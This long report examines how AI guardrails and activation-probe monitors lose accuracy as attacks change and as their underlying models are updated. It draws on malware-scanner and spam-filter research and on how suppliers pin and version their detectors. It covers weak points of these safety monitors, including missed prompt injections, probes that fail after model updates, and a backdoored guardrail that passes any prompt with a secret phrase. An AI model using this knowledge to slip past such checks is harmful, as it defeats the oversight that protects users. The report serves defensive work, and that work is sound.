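Guardrails such as Prompt Guard 2 and Qwen3Guard take text as input, so their score for a given prompt stays the same when an operator replaces the main model. A guardrail that checks answers may still face drift, because the new model writes differently. A probe takes the main model's activations as input. This takes little extra compute because the main model has already computed them, but the probe was trained to detect harm from one model's activations, and updating the model changes them. Classifiers that take embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text) have the same problem when the model that computes the embeddings is updated.

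Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that very small changes in a model's embeddings can ruin a classifier trained on them. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a Qwen model's embeddings, froze it, and simulated model updates by artificially shifting the embeddings. With random noise of size 0.02, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 80%, so an operator monitoring confidence would have seen little sign of trouble.

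But the shift was much larger than it sounds. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a rotation of about one degree. Their formula adds noise of size 0.02 separately to each of 896 coordinates, in an embedding whose total length is 1. The combined noise has a length of about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6,$$

which is more than half the length of the embedding and turns it by about 30 degrees. The paper's appendix also warns that real updates may behave differently from the simulated ones.

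Real updates can move activations about as far as random noise does with hardly any effect on AUC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. In the reasoning models, the activations for individual prompts rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees. Yet across all eight successors, AUC on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Random noise presumably does more damage because it moves each prompt's activations independently, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts together, while a real update moves similar prompts in similar ways.

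Not every probe is so robust. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two models after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, was almost harmless, lowering AUC by at least 5 points in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal data degraded most, and probes that separate requests a model should refuse from safe lookalikes degraded least. Duan's results may look worse than Tsatsos's partly because Duan averaged over six fixed layers of each model, while Tsatsos picked the layers where probes worked best. In both studies, the information about harm mostly survived. When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

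A guardrail can behave differently after a model update even if its AUC stays stable. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same, but more harmless prompts end up above the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and then swapped in later public versions of each model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUC fell by 0.0058. After a different update, the true positive rate dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUC.

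The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine comparisons in which almost every probe was moved from a base model to its chat version, a bigger change than most operators would make. In the other nine comparisons, where most of the models already had chat training before the update, the rate at least doubled in two. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

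The attacks were identical before and after the update, but an operator could mistake the drop to 36.5% for a wave of new ones. Moving the threshold would recover most of the loss without new training examples.

### An experiment that would isolate age

To measure the effect of age, researchers would have to train the same guardrail several times on data up to successive dates and test every version on later attacks. Let $m(c,t)$ be the false negative rate on attacks that first appeared in month $t$, for a version trained on data from before month $c$. The false negative rate of a version that is $a$ months old then splits into two parts:

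$$m(t-a,\,t) = \underbrace{m(t,\,t)}_{\text{missed even by a fresh version}} + \underbrace{m(t-a,\,t) - m(t,\,t)}_{\text{due to age}}$$

Suppose a version trained on data from before January misses 20% of the attacks that first appear in December, and a version trained on data from before December misses 14% of them. Age then accounts for 6 percentage points. The other 14 come from narrow training, attacks that are hard to recognise, and attacks too new for any version to have learned. Testing both versions on the same attacks avoids mistaking a month of unusually difficult attacks for ageing.

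The comparison works only if the versions differ only in date. They need the same architecture, the same number of training examples and the same kinds of source, because a version with more data might perform better for that reason alone. Each version also needs its threshold set to the same false positive rate on harmless prompts from the test month. The researchers should date attacks by first appearance and group reworded copies with the original, so that old attacks aren't counted as later ones. The pretrained model that all the versions start from has to be older than the test attacks. Otherwise its training data may already include them from the web, which would make the old versions look better than they were and hide some of the ageing.

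Piet and colleagues come closest to answering this by comparing a frozen detector with one retrained weekly. Retraining removed more than 90% of the frozen detector's misses, so age accounts for nearly all of them. That share doesn't apply to guardrails in general, because the training and test prompts came from the same sources, which gave narrow training little chance to cause errors. To measure the effects of both age and narrow training, the experiment would also need leave-one-dataset-out testing, with dated attacks from a source that none of the versions had trained on. Researchers have long tested malware classifiers in time order, but nobody appears to have published a full comparison of this kind for guardrails.

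## What do malware scanners and spam filters show about ageing detectors?

Malware classifiers seem to age faster than the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months. The evidence on how they age is also much better, because researchers have large collections of malware samples labelled by date. But the speed of decline varies so much between products and file types that it would be a mistake to apply any one figure to guardrails.

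### Testing in time order

Published classifiers for Android malware once reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, which made the problem look nearly solved. On this scale, F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the true positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how researchers had run their tests. It retested classifiers from earlier papers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. One was Drebin, which scores an app by features such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Drebin's F1 was 0.91 when apps from all three years were mixed together in training and testing, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015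 and 2016. The F1 of MaMaDroid, which looks at how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

Mixing dates across the training and test data raises a classifier's test score because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data, so the classifier can recognise that family's other members in the test. In real use, new families appear after training has ended.

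Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training sample is older than every test sample.
- The harmless and malicious samples in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier can tell them apart by their age, for example by noticing functions that Android introduced after the malware was written.
- The share of malware in the test matches its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

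Breaking the third rule can make a poor classifier look excellent. After training on data that was 90% malware, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.30 on a test with 10% malware and 0.96 on a test with 90%. The second score is barely better than the 0.95 a program would get by calling every app malicious.

The third rule matters less for Piet and colleagues' study, even though about one in six of their prompts is a jailbreak, because they reported the share of jailbreaks caught at a fixed false positive rate. Neither rate depends on the proportion of jailbreaks in the test data. The rule matters more for guardrail tests that report F1 or accuracy, which can change with that proportion.

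### How fast Android classifiers decline

A single F1 for two years of testing hides when the failures happened. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate F1 separately for each month and summarise the curve by its area under time (AUT):

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score in test period $k$, and $N$ is the number of periods. Suppose a classifier's F1 is 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 in four successive months. The numerator is then 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 1.90, and dividing by three gives about 0.63. This is an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others.

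AUT is useful for ranking classifiers over a given period, but it doesn't measure ageing by itself. A classifier with the same four scores in reverse order would also get 0.63, although it improved every month. To see the decline, one has to calculate AUT over shorter windows. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) did this with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, using 2014 for training and the next four years for testing. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin.

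| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The 2018 study found that the neural network lasted longer than Drebin, but its test covered only two years. Over four years, the advantage disappeared. The decline was also uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, recovered to 0.55 by the third quarter of 2018, and then dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter. An operator who checked only during the recovery could have concluded that the classifier was getting better.

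Most of the drop in performance came from missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin's monthly true positive rate averaged 0.39, while its precision averaged 0.75. Ageing explains only part of the gap between the mixed and time-ordered tests. In the first three months after training, Drebin's AUT was 0.75, compared with an F1 of 0.85 when Kan and colleagues mixed the dates. Much of that early gap is probably because mixing the dates gave the classifier an unfair advantage by letting it see every malware family in training.

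A small number of features may cause most of the decline. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, studied a Drebin classifier on Pendlebury and colleagues' data. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that an app has, and calls the app malicious if the total (plus a constant) is at least zero. The average score of malware therefore changes over time at a rate of about

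$$\sum_j w_j m_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $m_j$ is the monthly change in the share of malware that has it. If a permission with a weight of 2 becomes 3 percentage points less common in malware each month, the average score falls by 0.06 a month. The average malicious app's score dropped below zero after ten months, while the average for harmless apps hardly moved.

Angioni and colleagues calculated these products from trends within the training year and found that about 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the expected decline. Some were signs of malware that was dying out. Others, mostly common web addresses, were typical of harmless apps, but malware had begun to use them too. Limiting the weights of these features slowed the decline. This suggests that a developer can partly predict how a simple classifier will age, although a guardrail built on a language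 model has no comparable list of readable features.

Results for other file types are very different. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of Windows programs and tested it on the following 21 months, where it had an AUT of 0.80. Some of its decline wasn't due to age, because the dataset's creators deliberately included harder malware in the second year. A classifier trained on four weeks of PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks, with no clear decline. Ten weeks is a short test, but Kan and colleagues also suggest that PDF files and Windows change more slowly than the Android ecosystem.

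### Twelve years of Android apps

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, extend the record with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because too few were available. They trained several classifiers on apps from 2013. These are the results for LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, when it read features similar to Drebin's:

| Test apps | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
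| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Almost all of the loss happened within the first four years. AUC fell much less than F1, so some of the loss probably came from a badly placed threshold, which an operator could correct without retraining. Results also varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in the two later periods, so the small difference between those periods means little.

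Kamol and colleagues found that a program's behaviour ages faster as a clue than its code, even though malware has to do something harmful whatever it looks like. LightGBM's F1 for 2018–2025 was 0.25 when it used only records of what the apps did in a test environment. Combining behaviour, code features and program structure gave an F1 of 0.48, better than any one of them alone.

Harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones. A detector can get worse even if attackers do nothing new, because ordinary software becomes different from what the detector learned to treat as normal. The same could happen to a guardrail when users find new ways to use a chatbot.

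All of these Android scores are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers took their labels from VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. They labelled an app malicious if at least four scanners flagged it and harmless if none did, and they discarded the doubtful apps in between. Kamol and colleagues also used a higher share of malware than some real settings would have, which raises F1.

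### What it costs to keep up

Kan and colleagues compared three ways to slow the decline. The most labour-intensive is to label every new app each month and retrain on all of them. Active learning takes less work because people label only the apps with the least certain classifications. With rejection, the classifier sets doubtful apps aside for someone to inspect and is not retrained. The scores are AUT over four years.

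| Strategy | Apps to label or inspect | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Set doubtful apps aside | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

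Labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half the improvement of labelling all of them. Both TESSERACT papers cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling 1% takes 25 days of work spread over four years, while labelling all of them takes about 2,500 days, which is longer than the test itself.

Rejection seems the worse choice here, since it required more inspections than the 10% option and helped much less. The comparison is a little unfair to rejection, because a real company would surely add the apps it inspected to its training data. Rejection also depends on being able to identify which of the classifier's decisions are likely to be wrong. In Pendlebury and colleagues' two-year test, it raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72 but lowered MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.28.

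The two cheaper options, quarantine and active learning, are less useful for guardrails than for malware scanners and spam filters. A chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, so the guardrail can't hold a prompt until someone reads it, though it can pass the prompt to a larger classifier. Active learning is more practical, but it finds only the mistakes with borderline scores. The injection detectors that Biswas tested gave many of the attacks they missed a score close to zero, so an operator who labelled only borderline prompts would rarely see those attacks.

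The retraining results also depend on hindsight. Antivirus scanners sometimes change their verdict on an app, and Pendlebury and colleagues note that verdicts take about a year to settle, so they chose apps old enough for their verdicts to have settled. An operator retraining in March 2015 would have had only the verdicts available then, some of them wrong, so monthly retraining would probably work less well in practice than it does in the table.

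Regular labelling doesn't stop the decline over longer periods either. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that picks 400 apps a month for labelling and then retrains the classifier. Its F1 was 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016–2017 and 0.71 on those from 2018–2025. The last score is about twice LightGBM's without updates, although the classifiers also differ in other ways. Another adaptation method, CADE, scored only 0.21 on the same recent apps with the same labelling budget, so how an operator chooses and uses the labels matters a great deal.

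### Signatures and new malware

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Someone has to find and analyse a malicious program before there is a signature for it, so even a fully updated scanner lacks signatures for the newest malware.

In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian measured how far antivirus scanners lag behind new malware. They had 7,220 malware samples collected over a year, updated ten scanners the day after collection ended, and kept the signatures fixed from then on. The table gives the share of samples that a single scanner detected on average and the share that at least one of the ten detected.

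| Samples collected in the last | Single scanner | Any of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 82% | 98% |
| 3 months | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| Month | 63.1% | 95.0% |
| Week | 59.6% | 94.4% |
| Day | 52% | 88% |

No customer could have been more up to date than these scanners, so installation delays played no part in the misses. The figures for the last day are shaky, because the collection grew by only about 20 samples a day on average. The weekly figures are more reliable, and they show that most of the failures were avoidable. A single scanner missed about 40% of the week's malware, but all ten together missed less than 6%. For most of the malware that one company missed, another company already had a way to detect it. (Blocking whatever any of ten scanners flags would also combine their false alarms, so this isn't a free improvement.)

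Oberheide and colleagues also used a year of weekly McAfee signature files to see when each sample became detectable. The average wait was about 48 days, counting only the 5,147 samples that an update eventually caught. If McAfee missed most of the other 2,073 all year, the typical wait was longer.

A test by Cyveillance, a security company critical of signatures, found a similar pattern. According to SecurityWeek's *Signature Based Anti-Virus Test Results*, thirteen products detected 18.9% of new malware at first, 45.7% by the eighth day and 61.7% after 30 days. Detection hardly improved after three weeks, so malware that the antivirus companies hadn't noticed by then would apparently stay unnoticed for some time.

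These tests vary the age of the malware. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) instead kept the defence fixed, as Piet and colleagues did with their jailbreak detector. AV-Comparatives stopped updates for twelve products on 3 March 2015, disconnected them from the internet, and tested them on 1,463 malware samples that first appeared shortly afterwards. Bitdefender protected against 99% of the samples, Kaspersky 92%, Avast 67%, Microsoft 53% and ThreatTrack's Vipre 47%.

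The products were equally old, so their age can't explain this range. The better ones were more successful at detecting malware from general signs and from what a program did once it was running. Bitdefender raised 9 false alarms in a related test and Avast raised 77, so the better products didn't simply block more of everything. The true range may be wider, because companies could choose whether to take part. For guardrails, this suggests that how a developer builds and trains a detector can matter more than the date of its last update, at least for the first few weeks.

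Many scanners now keep part of their knowledge on the supplier's servers. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) therefore scans each sample both offline and online. In a MalwareTips forum thread, *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026*, a member gives Panda's detection rates as 56.1% offline and 88.2% online. The difference shows how much less a product can detect when it has only the data stored on the device, though an offline scanner isn't necessarily an old one.

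### Computers with expired antivirus

Infection rates give some idea of how much harm an outdated scanner does, which laboratory tests can't show. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* uses data from the first half of 2014 on Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks, most of them presumably home computers. About 9.3% had expired antivirus software, often because a free trial had ended. The software still ran but no longer received updates. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives the infection rates for three of the groups below, and MajorGeeks' *Is your AV software running?* gives the rate for the group with outdated signatures.

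| Antivirus software | Infected computers |
|---|---|
| Active and up to date | 0.6% |
| Not expired, but with outdated signatures | 1.9% |
| Expired | 2.2% |
| None | 2.4% |

If antivirus software were the only difference between these groups, an up-to-date scanner would prevent 1.8 infections per 100 computers and an expired one would prevent 0.2, almost 90% fewer.

That estimate is almost certainly too high. People who ignore expiry warnings may also be less careful about what they download. Some malware switches off antivirus software or blocks its updates, in which case the infection caused the outdated signatures. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 test, in which most of the frozen products still stopped more than half of new malware. One likely reason for the difference is that those products were only slightly out of date, while many of the expired ones must have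 gone without updates for months.

Still, even a much smaller effect would justify automatic updates, despite the risk that a faulty update breaks computers. An expired scanner is also easy to mistake for a working one because it still scans files and occasionally finds something, and a pinned guardrail has the same problem.

### Spam reports and phishing lists

Spam filters have an advantage over malware scanners because ordinary people can recognise most spam. When someone reports a message in their inbox as spam, the email provider gets a labelled example of what its filter missed. When someone moves a message out of the spam folder, the provider gets an example of legitimate mail that the filter wrongly flagged. A provider with millions of users can learn of a new spam campaign soon after it starts and retrain its filter on real mail without paying anyone to label it.

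These labels are far from perfect. People report newsletters as spam after forgetting they signed up for them, and many never check their spam folder, so the provider hears less about wrongly blocked mail. Spammers can also open their own accounts and mark their messages as legitimate. But a provider can compare reports from many people before acting on them, and mistakes matter less when there are so many labels.

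Guardrails rarely get user reports of the attacks they miss. The person who sees a successful jailbreak is usually the attacker, who has no reason to report it. The victim of a successful prompt injection may never see the hidden instruction or learn that an AI agent followed it. Honest users do complain when a guardrail blocks them, so an operator who relied on user reports would hear mostly about false positives and might respond by making the guardrail more lenient.

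Phishing sites, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords or card numbers, can disappear before a detector is updated to block them. Browsers used to check addresses mainly against a list of dangerous sites stored on the user's computer. Google moved Chrome's standard protection to real-time checks in 2024, explaining that Chrome refreshed its stored list every 30 to 60 minutes, while the average malicious site existed for less than ten.

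Suppose Google had listed a site the moment it went up, and the site lasted ten minutes. If browsers updated their copies of the list every 30 minutes, only a third would have received the new entry before the site disappeared, or a sixth if they updated every 60 minutes. Chrome now checks unfamiliar addresses with a server as the user opens them, sending them in a form designed to hide from Google which site the user is visiting. Google expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts.

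A hosted guardrail has the same advantage over a downloaded copy. But real-time checks only deliver the supplier's existing knowledge sooner. AV-Comparatives makes this point about antivirus software, where online lookups mostly rely on lists of known malware. In its 2014 test, some products took several weeks to cover all the samples, even with their online services.

### Where guardrails differ

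As with all of these systems, attackers respond to whatever a guardrail blocks, and reliable labels arrive late. But some differences between guardrails and these systems should make guardrails age more slowly.

Rewording a jailbreak takes little effort. Malware authors also disguise their programs automatically, but each new version still has to run. An attacker can ask a language model for a hundred paraphrases of a prompt and try them all within minutes. This would easily defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. But a guardrail built on a language model responds to meaning as well as wording, so it classifies many paraphrases the same way as the original. This may be one reason Piet and colleagues' frozen detector declined so slowly compared with Drebin. Another is that their attackers kept reusing the same 76 exploits.

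Whether a prompt is harmful also depends more on context and policy than whether a program is malware. A program that steals passwords is malicious on almost any computer and will still count as malware in ten years. The same prompt can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, and a rule change can make old training labels wrong, which hardly ever happens with malware. Antivirus software has ambiguous cases too, so the difference is one of degree. Several scanners in Oberheide and colleagues' system flagged PsExec, a tool for controlling other computers remotely, and the researchers could tell its use was legitimate only by checking who had run it and what it had done.

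The most important difference between malware scanners and guardrails may be the supply of samples. VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to Kamol and colleagues. Many of those files must be harmless or duplicates, but the supply is still far larger than for guardrails. Piet and colleagues' whole dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks, most of them simulated. There is no exchange of comparable size for prompts, and one would be harder to build because real prompts often contain private information, and companies that disagree about what counts as harmful can't simply adopt one another's labels.

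Antivirus companies can also license a competitor's scanner. Among the frozen products in 2015, Bitdefender came first and Vipre came last. By March 2026, Vipre was using Bitdefender's engine. A guardrail developer can similarly copy a competitor's open-weight model, but that provides only what the competitor knew when it released the model. The CloudAV results suggest that a continuous exchange could add a lot, since most of the new malware that one scanner missed was already detected by another.

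## Why do applications keep running old guardrails, and who must update them?

A downloaded guardrail usually stays as it is until someone replaces it, unlike antivirus software on a home computer, which normally checks for updates automatically, often several times a day. Nobody appears to have counted how many applications run an outdated guardrail, but suppliers' documentation shows many ways an application can miss a new version. Most of the laws that might require developers to install updates are not yet in force, and none mentions guardrails.

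### How a new version fails to arrive

Many downloadable guardrails are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Each model has a repository, and each change to the repository gets a commit hash, a long string that identifies one state of the files. A developer can pin the guardrail to one version by writing that version's hash into the application's code.

Leaving out the hash does not always get an application the new guardrail, because suppliers often publish it under a new name. Meta tells developers to migrate from Prompt Guard to Prompt Guard 2, but Prompt Guard 2 has its own repositories, so an application that requests the latest files from the old repository still gets the old guardrail. Similarly, according to the *InjecGuard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, PIGuard is the renamed successor to InjecGuard, whose old repository stays up for compatibility.

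This is common across language models. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of major and 65% of minor version releases were missing from the model owner's repositories, and that owners often used a separate repository for each release. Watching the supplier's code on GitHub isn't a reliable substitute, since *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes models that appeared on Hugging Face before any related activity on GitHub.

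Switching to the new name can also mean rewriting code. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections. Meta dropped it from the second because, according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the company found the goal behind the label too broad to be useful. An application that blocks inputs labeled "injection" would need new logic as well as a new threshold.

Software libraries add another step to updating a guardrail. Each release of LLM Guard, an open-source library from the security company Protect AI, specifies which models it uses. Protect AI's *Changelog* records five changes to the models behind the library's injection scanner between September 2023 and April 2024, each in a new release. The April 2024 release introduced the second version of Protect AI's own detector and pinned every model to a specific revision, so that a given release always loads the same files. Developers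 who wanted the new detector had to upgrade the library, unless they configured the model themselves.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, used the same detector and needed its own code change. LangChain's code history shows that someone from Protect AI proposed the change the day after the company released the new version. Developers of applications built on LangChain still had to install a release that included the change.

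Even an unpinned application can run an old copy of a model. Hugging Face's download software keeps models on disk and normally checks the website for newer files before using them. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains that if the website doesn't respond within ten seconds, the software uses the copy on disk. In offline mode it doesn't check at all. A site that keeps its computers off the internet has to work this way, and someone has to carry in each new version by hand. The software also checks only when the application loads the model, so a server that runs for months without restarting won't pick up new files until it restarts.

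Some suppliers ship a guardrail as a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) lists a container from June 2025 with the version number 2.0.152 and the tag "stable". The container included a model that Lakera had improved using observed mistakes. A supplier can later attach the same tag to a newer image, but containers already running don't change. The customer has to download the new image and restart.

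The developer of an app that uses Apple's built-in model can't update the guardrail, because it comes with the operating system. Users who postpone a system update keep the old guardrail in the meantime, and those whose phones are too old for the update never get the new one.

Finally, there may be no new version to install. Protect AI published the last release of LLM Guard in May 2025, and its changelog lists no further change of injection model. According to Grepture's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, the company archived the project on 9 July 2026, which made its code read-only (Grepture sells an alternative). Cankurt's *LLM Guard* reports that Protect AI no longer maintains the library or its models, although the package still installs normally. A developer who installs it in December 2026 gets an injection detector from April 2024, which Protect AI's documentation, *Prompt Injection Scanner*,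 describes as still being tested.

This is the ProtectAI v2 detector that missed 65% of harmful injections in Biswas's test. Many of those misses probably had little to do with age, but nobody at Protect AI will fix them now. LLM Guard Rails continues the project under a different package name, so upgrading the original package won't install it. Its advertised fixes include patches for security flaws in LLM Guard's dependencies, which are worth having but don't help the injection detector recognize new attacks.

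### The case for pinning

Developers have good reasons to pin a guardrail to a fixed version. If the guardrail can change without notice, failures are hard to investigate. Suppose a bank's chatbot blocks a customer's question on Tuesday and answers it on Wednesday. Without a fixed version, the bank can't easily tell whether the guardrail or something else changed. A company that spent weeks testing a guardrail before launch would also like to run the version it tested.

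Applications also keep running old guardrails because a new version may score the same prompt differently, even when the model stays the same, so their existing thresholds may no longer fit. The last release of LLM Guard changed how it calculates risk scores, and Protect AI marked the change as one that could break existing applications.

Pinning also protects against tampering. Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems in Python code, flags model downloads that don't specify an exact commit. Bandit's *B615* explains that an attacker who gains control of a repository could replace its files, and applications that follow the repository would load the replacements. A label such as "v1.0.0" isn't enough, because the attacker can attach it to different files. A replaced guardrail could behave normally except for letting through any prompt that contains a secret phrase, which ordinary tests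 would be unlikely to reveal. By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Retriever library won't load a model that has no pinned revision.

For guardrails downloaded from Hugging Face, these arguments for pinning seem decisive. When a successor has a new name, even an unpinned application doesn't receive it, so pinning gives up only small changes within the old repository. The application lacks a person whose job is to look for successors and test them. Pinning a hosted service gives up more, because the supplier does deliver new versions under the same name.

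### What a version number fixes

Google's Model Armor, a hosted service that screens prompts and answers, has tried both approaches. Until May 2026, Google changed the guardrail in place and customers couldn't choose a version. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list upgrades to its injection and jailbreak detector in March, June and September 2025 and in January and March 2026. Some upgrades reached only certain regions. The June 2025 announcement covered one US region, and customers in Mumbai and Singapore got an upgrade in January 2026.

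Google Cloud customers can now select a numbered filter version or one of two names, "Latest" and "Stable", that point to different versions over time. *Set the filter version* recommends Latest for testing and lists Stable as the default. Google promotes a version to Stable after rigorous testing, steady daily use and few customer problems, or sooner if a critical threat requires it.

Version 3, with a new model for detecting injections and jailbreaks, came out on 25 May 2026. Google first announced that it would become Stable on 31 August, but this happened in most regions on 18 September, 116 days after the release. Customers who kept the default setting therefore used an older detector through the summer while a newer one was available. A supplier's caution can delay an update to a hosted guardrail by months, even though customers have nothing to install. This caution has some value,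 since a faulty detector would affect every customer on the default at once.

The delay also depends on location. When version 3 became Stable elsewhere, Seoul stayed on version 1, which is dated January 2025. The detector there may be newer than that date suggests, because Google opened the service in Seoul only in March 2026 and four days later announced better injection detection, without naming any regions.

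Selecting a version number does not guarantee that the guardrail stays the same either. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* shows that Google changed version 4 on 12 November 2026, raising its detection of injections and jailbreaks, and kept the number. Google did this even though its instructions say that behaviour is fixed for customers who select a number such as v4. It had also changed version 3 in July, before promoting it to Stable. Perhaps Google considers a version final only after promotion. A customer who had pinned version 4 and tuned a threshold to it would still have had to recheck the threshold in November.

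At other suppliers, the version number can refer to something other than the model. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails lets customers save numbered versions, but these are snapshots of the customer's own settings, such as which topics to block. Requests to Microsoft's Prompt Shields specify a version of the programming interface, which sets the format of requests and replies. Customers can't tell from either number when the supplier last retrained the detector. OpenAI's dated moderation snapshot is clearer because the date refers to the model itself.

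### How far behind are applications?

Software researchers call the gap between the version an application runs and the newest available version "technical lag." No published study appears to have measured it for guardrails. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It compares 2,814 pairs of successive releases from 310 open-source projects that use models from Hugging Face. Developers changed at least one model in 14.4% of the pairs and at least one ordinary software library in 38.1%.

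Of 1,426 model changes, 1,263 added a model or a new use of one, and only 44 replaced one model with another. Developers gave a reason for 328 of the changes. Of those, 120 were made to add new functions, and only 11 were responses to an update of a model or other software that the project relied on. Developers usually seem to add a model to make the application do something new, and then leave it unchanged.

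These figures measure how often projects change models, not how far behind they are, since a project may have kept a model because nothing better existed. Banyongrakkul and colleagues also identified models by name, so they couldn't detect new files released under an old name. But they selected active projects with regular releases, and neglected projects are probably further behind.

Tools may explain part of the difference between models and libraries. Python projects usually list their libraries in a standard file, which automated services can read to suggest upgrades. Models often appear only in the code, and Banyongrakkul and colleagues had to search for 355 code patterns to find them. A service that reads only the standard file would not detect that Prompt Guard has a successor.

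Download counts suggest that superseded guardrails remain in wide use. Hugging Face's record for the original Prompt Guard shows about 4.5 million downloads, a count that normally covers the previous 30 days. The record dates from after 12 November 2025, more than six months after Meta released Prompt Guard 2. An undated list of models from Protect AI, probably from around the end of 2024, shows 20,300 downloads for the company's first injection detector and 67,300 for the second. The old version accounted for 23% of the combined downloads.

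These download figures make it likely that some applications still use the old guardrails, but they can't show how many. One server can download the same model thousands of times, and researchers download old detectors for comparison. Protect AI's list also shows 13,500 downloads for an entry named "test-public-repo", which presumably no application uses as a guardrail.

Meta's own test gives an estimate of how much protection an application misses by keeping an old guardrail. The original Prompt Guard prevented 67.6% of attacks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2%. Meta has an interest in showing that its new product is better, and it changed the guardrail's design as well as its training data, so age alone doesn't explain the gap. But an application that didn't switch missed the whole improvement, whatever caused it.

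Suppliers of hosted guardrails could easily measure how far applications lag behind the latest version. Google includes the version and its release date in every reply, so it can presumably see how much traffic still goes to old versions. It doesn't seem to have published the numbers.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an application updates its guardrail every 90 days, and new versions come out at times unrelated to that schedule. The application then installs a new version zero to 90 days after its release, or 45 days (1,080 hours) on average. Suppose also that building the fix takes 90 hours, the slow end of what Sangfor reported for retraining by hand. Leaving out the time to notice the attack and release the fix, the average delay is 90 + 1,080 = 1,170 hours.

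If automation cuts the building time to 16 hours, Sangfor's best figure, the delay falls by only about 6%, to 1,096 hours, even though the developers work more than five times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other schedules. All the schedules are invented.

| Application updates every | Average wait | Total, 90-hour build | Total, 16-hour build | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1,080 hours | 1,170 hours | 1,096 hours | 6% |
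| 30 days | 360 hours | 450 hours | 376 hours | 16% |
| 7 days | 84 hours | 174 hours | 100 hours | 43% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 102 hours | 28 hours | 73% |

Installing updates monthly instead of quarterly cuts the delay by 62%, even if each update takes just as long to build. Faster retraining becomes the better investment only once applications install updates within a few days.

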